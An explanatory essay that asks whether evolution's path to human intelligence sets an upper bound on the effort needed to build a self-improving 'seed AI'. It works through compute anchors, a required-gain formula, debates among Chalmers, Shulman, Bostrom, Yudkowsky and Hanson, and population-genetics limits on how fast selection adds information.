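# How much intelligence it takes to start a self-improving process, judged from what evolution did without any

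## The question and the terms of the estimate

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine builds a better machine designer than itself, that machine does the same, and repeated improvement takes machine ability far beyond human ability. The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

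Good's condition is a very demanding starting point, and there is one known case in which a process that falls far short of it produced an intelligence. Natural selection is the process by which random heritable variants that leave more offspring become common. It has no foresight and cannot do computer science, but it produced humans, who can. Yudkowsky (2013) concluded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Good's condition looks sufficient for an explosion but "far more than necessary", and that human evolution puts a strong upper limit on how sophisticated a procedure has to be, in principle, to arrive at a human-level design.

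In a short piece three years earlier, Good (1962) supposed that people who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The lizard-level machine is only a stage in the engineers' own work. The first machine to design anything has Newton's gifts and an education, so the puzzle about natural selection remains.

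Evolution managed without intelligence partly because it had an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms lived before humans appeared. No engineering project can test anything like that many designs, so evolution's success alone doesn't show how much intelligence an AI project can do without. That also depends on how much better each trial must be to make up for having far fewer of them.

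### Natural selection as a search

A search here means any procedure that tries out designs and keeps the better ones. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences) measures the power of such a procedure by how small a target it can hit in how large a space. Car parts put together at random will almost never make something that travels, so a process that produces working cars is hitting a very small target. Human engineers hit very small targets in this sense, and so does natural selection, which produces working cats.

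The procedure has few steps. Copying errors alter some genes (mutation). In sexual species, each offspring also receives a new mix of its parents' genes (recombination). Carriers of some variants leave more offspring than carriers of others, so those variants become common over the generations (selection). The process then repeats in the altered population.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described evolution as the limiting case of design-and-test "where intelligence equals zero". Mutations change single genetic letters, not functional parts. Selection tests whole organisms, so a useful mutation is lost if the animal carrying it dies of something else. Selection also depends only on situations that organisms have actually met, not on reasoning about what may come next.

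A human designer has three things that this procedure lacks: foresight, a model of the world, and abstraction.

An engineer can design several interdependent parts together, but evolution has no foresight, so a new part spreads only if it is useful immediately. In Yudkowsky's simplified example, an eye needs five independent genes (for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve), each present in 20% of a population. The chance that one individual has all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125, and selection can hardly favour a combination that almost nobody carries. Complex organs therefore have to evolve in layers, with each new part spreading after the parts it depends on have become nearly universal.

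Evolution has no model of the world, so it can reject a bad design only by building it and letting it fail. It also lacks abstraction, so it cannot generalize from a failure. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers before, and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

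The genetic code is an example of what these limits prevent. DNA has 64 three-letter "words" (codons), which specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some of the spare codons could specify new amino acids and so widen the range of possible proteins. But changing the meaning of one codon alters every gene that contains it, and the organism would survive only if a vast number of matching corrections were made at the same moment. Natural selection cannot coordinate even a few such changes, though a programmer could make the equivalent changes in code with a search-and-replace.

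A self-improving process uses its gains to find further gains. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper separates a weak form from a strong one, and the difference matters for any comparison with AI. In the weak form, a roughly constant improver works on a growing stock of material whose parts reinforce one another. Human evolution was like this, and so is human culture, where existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to get while the brain stays much the same. In the strong form, the gains also make the improver more capable. Natural selection has rarely come near the strong form. Read the Sequences counts cells, DNA and sexual recombination as products of evolution that changed how evolution worked. *Homo erectus* did not change how evolution worked, because mutations still arose at random and the process did not use *erectus* intelligence to choose among them.

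Evolution therefore reached human intelligence almost entirely without the feedback that is supposed to drive an intelligence explosion, so it is a pessimistic guide to a search that has such feedback. It is hard to say how pessimistic, because feedback from a weak improver may hardly help at all. The same essay compares this to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI" for a system with this feedback, defining it in a 2002 paper as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Academic writers later adopted the term. For example, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys kinds of self-improving software and the computational limits on it.

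Writers who use the term disagree about how capable a seed has to be. *Seed AI*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level and beyond by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is much more cautious. He warned that developers cannot count on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", that human programmers would probably do nearly all of the improving in the early stages, and that a young system could at first work only on small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance supplied by its programmers. On his account, most of the difficulty lies in making the seed, which the LessWrong entry
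 suggests would be easy.

The estimate must not settle that disagreement by definition. Here, a seed AI means a first AI system that can improve its own design, or its successor's, well enough for the improvement to continue. This definition doesn't set a level of intelligence, and it drops the requirement that the system edit its own source code, since an AI can also continue the process by designing the next AI.

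### Two questions that are easy to run together

The question is whether evolution's long path to human intelligence sets an upper limit on the effort needed to build a seed AI. If a search with no intelligence reached human level after a certain number of trials, then repeating those trials on a computer should do it too, and building a seed AI should never require more effort than that. This limit is only as reliable as the assumption that evolution's success was typical rather than a rare accident.

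The question is how many times more efficient than evolution the search must be. It matters because an upper bound on the computation needed can be correct but too high to be useful. If repeating evolution takes a hundred trillion times as much computation as researchers have, they know that their problem has a solution, but they still have to find a search that reaches one with a hundred-trillionth of the computation.

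People make two opposite mistakes here. Some infer that a seed AI will need little effort because evolution needed no intelligence, but they leave out the trials evolution needed. Others assume that building AI will take as much search as evolution did, although engineers can do better than random mutation. Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments for a similar reason. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem cannot be extremely hard for engineers, whatever method they use. The second is a proposal that engineers run an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. Only the second requires an estimate of how much search evolution did, but anyone who puts a number on the ratio needs that estimate too.

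### The bookkeeping

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. People often confuse the two, because some writers estimate the total computation in evolution's search and others estimate the speed a computer would need to finish it within a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so mistaking one figure for the other gives an error of a factor of about thirty million.

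Quantities this large are easiest to handle in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^41 is fifteen orders of magnitude larger than 10^26. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them.

The required gain is the factor by which a search must be more efficient than evolution's to succeed within an affordable amount of computation:

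**Required gain = C × f × n / B**

| Term | Meaning | First value |
|---|---|---|
| C | computation that evolution's search would cost, in FLOP | 10^41 |
| f | fraction of that search that engineers must repeat | 1 |
| n | number of Earth-like histories needed for each one that produces human-level intelligence | 1 |
| B | computation that a project can afford, in FLOP | 5 × 10^26 |

The formula is this reference's own way of combining the four quantities and is not a published result. Shulman and Bostrom discuss all four but do not multiply them together.

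The first value of C is the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. The value of B stands for what one very well-funded project can spend. Setting f to 1 means that engineers get nothing for free and must repeat the whole search. Setting n to 1 means that Earth was not lucky, and that any planet with a similar history would have done as well. Then:

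10^41 × 1 × 1 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

A project limited to B has to find a human-level design with one part in 200 trillion of C, the computation that evolution's search took. That is a little over 14 orders of magnitude less. The fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the Japanese K computer, performed about 10^16 FLOP/s. It would have needed some 1,600 years to perform B and about 3 × 10^17 years to perform C.

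Whether a saving of 14 orders of magnitude is realistic depends on how wasteful evolution was, which is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers running an evolutionary search could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but they had no good basis for estimating the saving, which they said might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 or 10 would fall far short, while 25 would be far more than enough. The first pass through the formula therefore can't settle whether the project would succeed, but it does show which corrections are large enough to matter.

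Because the terms multiply, correcting any of them changes the answer by the same factor. If only one Earth-like history in a thousand led to human-level intelligence, the required gain would rise to 2 × 10^17. If engineers had to repeat only a hundredth of the search, it would fall to 2 × 10^12. Doubling the budget only halves the required gain, to 10^14, so arguments over the exact size of B matter much less than arguments over C or n. Errors can also compound. If C is too high by three orders of magnitude and f by two, the required gain will be too high by five.

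The easiest mistake to make with this formula is to count the same saving twice. Shulman and Bostrom observe that engineers can run computers on electricity and so need not repeat the molecular evolution that gave cells their energy supply, which may have taken up a large part of all the selection that ever took place. C already reflects this saving, because the 10^41 figure counts only what nervous systems did and leaves out the molecules that evolved before neurons, so f should not be lowered for it. A saving can also be counted in both f and the gain. Much of natural selection acted on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, which an engineer would not select for. One can treat that as work to leave out, which lowers f, or as a more efficient search, which helps to supply the required gain, but not as both.

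Each later section revises one of these terms, estimates how much of the gain a smarter search could supply, or asks whether the search may stop before human level. Stopping early could change the answer more than any refinement of the figures. C covers the whole search for human intelligence, and a seed AI may not need all of it. If a system well short of a human scientist can already sustain self-improvement, the project only has to search until it finds that system, which can then improve itself the rest of the way.

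## Whether evolution's path puts an upper limit on the effort

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared building an intelligent machine with learning to fly. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he saw intelligent animals as similar evidence that people could build intelligent machines. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he wrote that evolution had produced several such animals despite its constraints, which "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

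A bird proves that flight is possible, but no fact about birds supports the claim that engineers can achieve it "in short order." The versions of the evolutionary argument differ mainly in how they try to get from the fact that something is possible to the claim that engineers can do it soon.

### From evolution's success to the engineers'

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in two premises:

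1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI before long, which he defines as within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention keeps people from using their ability to build it. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the same much faster.

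Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. One can deny that evolution produced human-level intelligence, or hold that it had help from a superintelligence or a nonmechanical process, that it needed a history too complex to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. He then reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in supernatural help or extraordinary luck must now deny that premise, and the second is easier to accept. The question of luck now falls under the first premise but remains unanswered, and the complexity of the history is still a reason to doubt the second.

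Chalmers connects the conclusion about human-level AI to the estimate for seed AI through what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. An artificial evolution that had reached human level probably would be extendible, since its designers could improve the algorithm or run it for longer. If that's right, an upper limit on the effort of reaching human-level AI is also an upper limit for seed AI, once the effort of the last extension is added. Chalmers allows that self-improvement might start below human level, which would take less effort, but he thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that it isn't obvious anything less intelligent can.

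Chalmers's second premise doesn't specify how people would build the AI. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that specify this in different ways. Both begin with two steps: evolution produced human intelligence, and if it did, doing so was "non-hard" for evolution. Non-hard means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence. The second step fails if human intelligence evolved on Earth only by luck.

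The next premises in the argument from problem difficulty are that a problem that was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably solve such a problem before too long. In effect, this means that the space of possible algorithms contains one that gives human-level intelligence on affordable hardware and is not too hard to find.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might require a search up to 30 orders of magnitude more efficient than a plain simulation of evolution. (The running calculation requires a gain of only 14 orders of magnitude, because it assumes that the simulation takes less computation than the top of their range and that more computation is available than a 2012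 supercomputer could provide.) They wrote that without an estimate of that gain, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

Yudkowsky compares human engineers with natural selection at every step toward greater ability, not only at the end. A difficulty curve shows how much effort each further step takes for a given kind of designer. He claims that the curve for human engineers should lie below the curve for natural selection. He expects mutation, recombination and selection to get stuck at points where engineers could continue by using foresight and abstraction, and he sees no reason to expect engineers to get stuck where natural selection would not.

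Natural selection has a head start of several hundred million years. Yudkowsky finds this less intimidating once one calculates how slowly selection works. A gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. But the curves can be compared only if they share a unit, and a generation of selection and a year of an engineer's work are different kinds of thing. The running calculation uses the FLOP as the shared unit, which suits a comparison between two computer searches much better than one between selection and thought.

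### Whether a designer can always match a blind search

All of these versions need some form of the premise that a designer can find anything a blind search can find, with no more effort.

Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, a very efficient device that evolution has produced only a handful of times. One is in ATP synthase, the rotating molecule that makes the cell's energy carrier, and selection has made this molecule close to perfectly efficient. Molecules assemble themselves, but an animal would have to grow a wheel from tissue, and hardly any of the stages between a limb and a wheel would be useful enough for selection to keep. Engineers can skip those stages and go straight to the finished design.

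This example shows that engineers can reach a design that evolution almost never reaches. The premise depends on the converse, that engineers can reach everything that evolution reaches, so the example supports it less than it seems to.

Self-replicating machines are evidence against that converse. A bacterium makes a complete working copy of itself from simple chemicals. Engineers have understood for decades what a machine would have to do to copy itself from raw materials, but they have never built one out of non-living parts. When Shulman and Bostrom consider evolving AI in robot bodies, they mention the difficulty of making robots that could "survive and reproduce in the wild".

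Natural selection cannot begin until something already copies itself, so it didn't produce the first replicator. But this point applies only to that first and simplest replicator, because selection went on to produce bacteria and rabbits, and engineers can't make those either. A stronger reply is that programs are trivially easy to copy, so an AI project doesn't have to work out how to build something that copies itself.

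The example is still useful because it suggests where the premise breaks. Evolution ran enormous numbers of trials on molecules, all at once and in the real world, which engineers can't do. If they could, they could use evolution's method whenever their own ideas ran out, and so would never need to do worse than evolution did. Designers already use blind search in this way on a small scale. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes automated searches over a few adjustable numbers, such as how many layers a network has, inside an algorithm that people designed. He expects such searches to play a part in building advanced AI, but doesn't think this makes the project resemble evolution.

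So the premise is fairly safe if it means that a designer who can run the same trials as a blind search needs no more trials than the search does. It is much less safe as a claim about what designers can do with the trials they can actually run.

The distinction bears on Shulman and Bostrom's objection to the argument from problem difficulty, which is that a problem that was non-hard for evolution might still be extremely difficult for engineers. Confidence in engineers is one possible reason to think otherwise, but it has to rest on evidence from outside the evolutionary argument, or the argument is circular. If that confidence is great enough, evolution becomes irrelevant, because very clever engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for a blind search.

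The safe form of the premise could avoid the circularity, because it assumes only that engineers can fall back on blind search. But they would then have to run as many trials as blind search takes. This turns the argument from problem difficulty into the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and Shulman and Bostrom had returned to problem difficulty because the evolutionary argument lacked an estimate.

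The other option is to supply the outside evidence, as Moravec did when he pointed to areas in which engineers had already overtaken evolution. This is legitimate, but most of the support for the argument then comes from the record of engineering. Evolution shows that a solution exists and, if Earth was not just lucky, that it isn't extremely rare.

### What the argument limits

A limit on "effort" could be a limit on how sophisticated the search algorithm has to be, how many trials it needs, or how many years the work takes. It's easy to establish one of these limits and then cite it as if it were another.

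Evolution puts a very low upper limit on the sophistication required, since a programmer can write its whole procedure in a page of code. Allowing for luck would barely change that limit. If only one Earth-like planet in a trillion produced intelligence, the same procedure would still succeed given about a trillion times as many trials. But the procedure worked in an environment that included a chemistry and a genetic system, and engineers would have to provide some equivalent.

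The argument also puts an upper limit on the number of trials, but that limit is the 10^41 FLOP of the running calculation, which is more computation than anyone can carry out. Even that figure may be too low to be an upper limit. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objected that the evolution anchor covers the computation in animals' brains and assumes that simulating the world around them would add little. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a fairly detailed world would probably fit within the same total. He added that he treats the anchor only as a loose upper limit, and that raising it by six orders of magnitude would hardly change his forecasts. That is reasonable for someone who expects AI to arrive by a route that needs much less computation. But when the anchor is used to calculate a required gain, the same increase would raise the answer from 2 ×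 10^14 to 2 × 10^20.

The argument by itself sets no limit on calendar time. Turning 10^41 FLOP into a date requires a forecast of how fast computing will grow. Shulman and Bostrom gave 6.7 years as the recent time for commodity computers to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, it would take about 96 years before a fixed amount of money could buy 2 × 10^14 times as much computation, and at half the rate it would take 192. Biology neither fixes the rate nor guarantees that it will last. The run itself would also take time once a fast enough computer existed. Kokotajlo accepted in the same exchange that delays within the machine could stretch the computation over decades. Chalmers's "within centuries" is also a judgement from outside the evolutionary argument. He chose it because it was cautious compared with other people's forecasts.

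Yudkowsky concedes something similar about his difficulty curves. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, they could still need another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution took far less time over that last stage than over everything before it. The engineers' curve could lie far below evolution's up to *erectus* and only slightly below it afterwards, and it would still be lower everywhere.

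He says he would be astonished if this happened. No observation suggests that the curves have such shapes, and anyone who can build *erectus* has already built most of a human brain. If it did happen, he would guess that the engineers had matched the performance of *erectus* by methods that didn't generalize, as chess programs match human players, and had never built anything like it. I think he passes over this possibility too quickly, because engineers don't have to go through evolution's stages in the same order.

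### The opposite inference

Some people draw the reverse conclusion from the same history, that AI must take a very long time because nervous systems took hundreds of millions of years to lead to human intelligence.

When a process reaches a goal, the effort it used is an upper limit on what the goal requires, but the goal may require less. To infer a minimum from evolution's history, one must also assume that its route was close to the easiest, or the only one. Judging the difficulty of the wheel by how long animals have gone without one, for example, would wrongly suggest that engineers could never build it.

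The number of years is a particularly poor guide because it depends on how long animals take to breed. At 25 years per generation, a single useful gene that needs 875 generations to spread takes almost 22,000 years. A programmer can put an improvement into every copy of a program on the same day. Evolution also wasn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and can delay maturity, and that where lives are short, an animal may die before benefiting from its capacity to learn. Selection may not have favoured more intelligence for much of the time evolution took.

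The inference would hold under some assumptions. If a mind could develop only by acting in the physical world in real time, engineers would have to give every candidate a robot body, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that repeating the important developments might then take millions of years. They doubted that a mind has to develop this way. Intelligence would probably evolve more efficiently in an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving than in a copy of nature.

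Arkady Plotnitsky, commenting on Chalmers's paper, suggested that evolution may have needed too much complexity for people to reproduce in any relevant time. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers agreed that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain does. He answered that engineers don't have to reproduce that history. They need a process that also produces an intelligent system, but it can take quite a different route. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument, and concluded that doubts about complexity and luck left the evolutionary argument with "a secondary role". His main argument for human-level AI became the possibility of simulating a brain in detail.

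### Search space, content and luck

Anyone running a search must first choose what to search through. Jennifer Lin raised this problem in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), a critique of the report in which Cotra proposed the evolution anchor. Nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. A space drawn too narrowly won't contain the design engineers want, and they may never find it in one drawn too widely. In either case, 10^41 FLOP would not be an upper limit.

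Evolution searched among the bodies that genes can build, and we know in hindsight that human brains were among them. Selection had also helped shape which bodies genes could build. Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's argument that the genome's organization is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search, and that it developed before nervous systems did. The evolution anchor leaves out that earlier period. This is fair if the period produced only things that engineers can get elsewhere, but not if it also produced an unusually good way of encoding brains.

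Kokotajlo replied to Lin that the disagreement came down to intuitions. By his account, she gave about a 50% chance that the brain has some special architecture that engineers would miss in this way, and Cotra gave about 10%. He thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI progress and what people know about the brain. Lin accepted the description but answered that the calculation can't persuade anyone while this quantity is left to intuition, because people who think the brain contains a lot of "special sauce" have no reason to find it convincing.

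*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists Lin's objection in a table of criticisms as one that raises the estimate by an unquantified amount. It fits better into the calculation as a separate probability, because a missing architecture makes the search fail however long it runs, rather than multiplying C by some factor. On the figures in that exchange, there is a 5% to 50% chance that the required gain of 2 × 10^14 doesn't apply.

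In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is one decisive design to find, because he sees intelligence as an accumulation of many separate tools and a lot of content. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that the team failed for lack of a few insights. He thinks that seeing modern software would hardly have helped Engelbart, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

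Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution offers a partial reply. Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Complex organs evolve in layers, so selection didn't have time to add many new, interdependent ones. What separates people from chimpanzees is probably a fairly small addition. The chimpanzee brain could still be a large collection of tools itself, but evolution had to find those without foresight too, so their number alone doesn't undermine the upper limit.

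Content is a more serious problem for the upper limit. Evolution's trials produced the brain that a child is born with, but a child who grew up without any culture could not do computer science. People took thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge a machine designer needs, and C includes none of that work. Strictly, then, evolution's path puts an upper limit only on the effort needed to build something that can learn to improve AI, which is less than a seed AI. The gap is smaller in practice, because people have written down much of this knowledge and engineers can train a system on it. Hanson's small insights may be harder to get, since many exist only in the habits of the people who do the work.

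In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel questions how much better a designer is than evolution. He grants that a designer has goals, thinks ahead, experiments directly, copies other people's solutions and can jump across gaps that would stop natural selection. But nobody can plan a discovery that nobody knows to look for, and he thinks a designer depends on "dumb luck" for such discoveries as much as evolution does.

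His evidence includes Moravec's own example, flight. Aircraft have not come close to birds and insects in energy efficiency or manoeuvrability. He says that engineers given a perfect artificial dragonfly, lacking only a design for its flight, could not supply one good enough to outcompete real dragonflies. His comparison of loads is less convincing, because the aircraft does better. A harpy eagle can lift about three quarters of its own weight, while a large Boeing freighter can take off with nearly its own empty weight in fuel and cargo. One reader also objected that such ratios are weak evidence about design, because small things are stronger for their weight than large ones. Engineers have beaten birds on some measures but not others, and the measure that matters for a seed AI is the ability to improve AI.

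Kruel also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later reader pointed out that one since has, by playing against itself. The program needed a great many trials, each taking little compute, and a clear way of scoring them, but its designer did not have to know in advance which strategies it would discover. Few problems in AI design allow both that many trials and such clear scoring.

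If Kruel is right about luck, the upper limit still stands, because a designer who is only as lucky as evolution does no worse than evolution. But a project can then expect intelligence to reduce the effort by less, which is a problem if it needs a reduction of 14 orders of magnitude. Kruel is mainly concerned, though, with improvement beyond the human level. He suspects that each discovery is farther away than the last, and that greater intelligence may not extend a designer's reach fast enough to keep up. Natural selection provides no precedent for improvement beyond that level, since it has never produced anything more intelligent than people.

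## Measuring what natural selection achieves in each generation

A designer who is no more likely than evolution to hit on an improvement may still be much faster, because natural selection takes a long time to spread a beneficial mutation through a population. Population genetics provides estimates of how long this takes.

### The spread of one mutation

Suppose that carriers of a new mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as the other members of a population of N individuals. The number s is the mutation's fitness advantage. Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations for what happens to it:

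**Chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s**

**Generations this takes ≈ 2 ln(N) / s**

The chance is low because the mutation starts in a single individual, which may die young or fail to mate for unrelated reasons. Luck matters much less once there are many carriers. The second formula comes from compound growth. The number of carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so one carrier's descendants need roughly ln(N)/s generations to make up half the population. The non-carriers then decline at the same rate, so they take as long again to disappear.

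A new mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance (2 × 0.03) of spreading through a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.1, so the spread takes 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. The mutation has to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy succeeds, and the 875 generations don't include that wait. A mutation with no effect would have a chance of about 1 in 500,000 in the simplest models, so selection makes success about 30,000 times as likely.

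Population size has little effect on how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread, since ten times as many animals would add only about 150 generations. The size of the mutation's advantage matters much more, because halving it halves the chance that the mutation spreads and doubles the time it takes. To show how poor this is by an engineer's standards, Yudkowsky imagines that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, with a 4% chance of spreading at all.

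### Changes that must wait for each other

About 440 million animals live and die during those 875 generations. Recombination lets selection spread many unrelated improvements through the same population at the same time, so that total overstates how many animals it takes to spread one mutation.

Mutations that depend on each other can't spread in parallel like this, which is why complex organs evolve in layers. Suppose that mutation B gives a 3% advantage, but only to animals that also carry A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is only 0.03%, and its chance of spreading is 0.06%. B is unlikely to spread until A is common. The number of steps that must happen one after another, called serial depth, limits complex designs even when selection is strong.

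The worked case gives a rough estimate of that limit. If 300,000 generations separate people from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, and each step has a 3% advantage and takes 875 generations, there was time for about 340 dependent steps. An advantage of 1% reduces that to about 115. If each step could begin once the one before it had reached half the population, there was time for perhaps twice as many. Any number of independent changes could have happened alongside these steps, but there wasn't time to build a new mechanism with thousands of layers that each depend on the last.

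Engineers also have to do some things in order, though they can often do them faster. Yudkowsky estimates that a line of descent has gone through between 10^8 and 10^11 generations since the Cambrian period, while a single 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 sequential operations a day. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because one operation does far less than a generation, in which whole animals live out their lives. A project gains from the processor's speed only if it can also test its candidates quickly.

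### How much information selection can add

Several biologists have measured selection in bits, because counting mutations is awkward when some matter far more than others. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so fixing one of DNA's four letters at one position takes two bits.

*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the approach to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that the number of deaths selection needs to fix a variant doesn't depend on how strong the selection is. Weak selection removes fewer animals in each generation but must continue for longer. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) treated this load of deaths as a measure of the information gained. His estimate of the load, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He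 concluded that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has c offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of them can replace their parents. Selection then adds at most about log2(c/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that shows in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to blue eyes only. All the animal's traits share the total, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

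The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure in 1999. In his model, each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. The population doubles in every generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain around √G bits with recombination. Random genomes differ in their number of good positions by around √G, so removing the lower half raises the average by a similar amount, and recombination then restores the variation for the next generation. A genome of 10^8 bits could gain about 10,000 bits per generation.

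Worden calls it absurd to assume that the contributions of genes simply add up. Every enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions has to work, so he thinks one should at least multiply the contributions. This objection alone is weaker than he supposes, because MacKay's selection depends only on which animals rank higher, and multiplying positive contributions ranks them in the same order as adding the logarithms. The model does fail when one part is useless without another, as in the case of A and B above. Worden imagines such a case, a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and has to evolve in ten successive stages, each worth a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations even if one animal in sixteen already has the right variant by chance. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

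*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit that doesn't require the effects of genes to add up. It defines information by how far selection moves the probable outcomes of evolution away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The gain per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 in asexual species, and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. (This C is not the computation term in the running calculation.) In the paper's example, N = 10^4, k = 2 and C = 0.03, which allows up to 600 bits per generation.

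| Limit | Main assumption | Bits per generation | Generations to gain 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | cost of 0.199 | 0.29 | 3.4 × 10^8 |
| Worden | four offspring per pair | 1 | 10^8 |
| MacKay, mutation only | genes add up | about 1 | about 10^8 |
| MacKay, with recombination | genes add up, G = 10^8 | about 10^4 | about 10^4 |
| Hledík and colleagues | weak selection on each gene | 600 | 1.7 × 10^5 |

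Hledík and colleagues explain why the early limits were so strict. When selection on a gene is weak, each unit of the cost of selection can yield up to N bits. When selection is so strong that only carriers reproduce, each unit yields one bit, because most of the cost speeds up the variant's spread and little of it raises the variant's chance of success. Kimura's and Worden's models left out chance, so they give the strict limit. Natural populations may stay far below the maximum of N bits.

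Their definitions of information also differ, which makes the comparison less exact, but different definitions don't always give very different results. For example, *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a measure based on reproduction. Under its assumptions, this measure's average value for a genome of three billion base pairs is within 71 bits of the standard measure's maximum.

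The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits (750 megabytes). Kimura's 10^8 bits would fill less than 2% of it. At 600 bits per generation, selection could fill a tenth of it in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Biologists can detect selection on less than 15% of the human genome. Even there, different sequences would often do the same job, so each base pair probably carries less than two bits.

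Limits of this kind are easy to get wrong. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argued that removing each harmful copying error takes about one death. He calculated that the genome can hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA, assuming one bit of selection per generation and one error per 10^8 letters copied. His own simulation of a sexual population did not match this limit. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the limit seemed to rise with the inverse square of the error rate. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation. Hledík and colleagues report a similar inverse-square result for populations in which mutations are very frequent.

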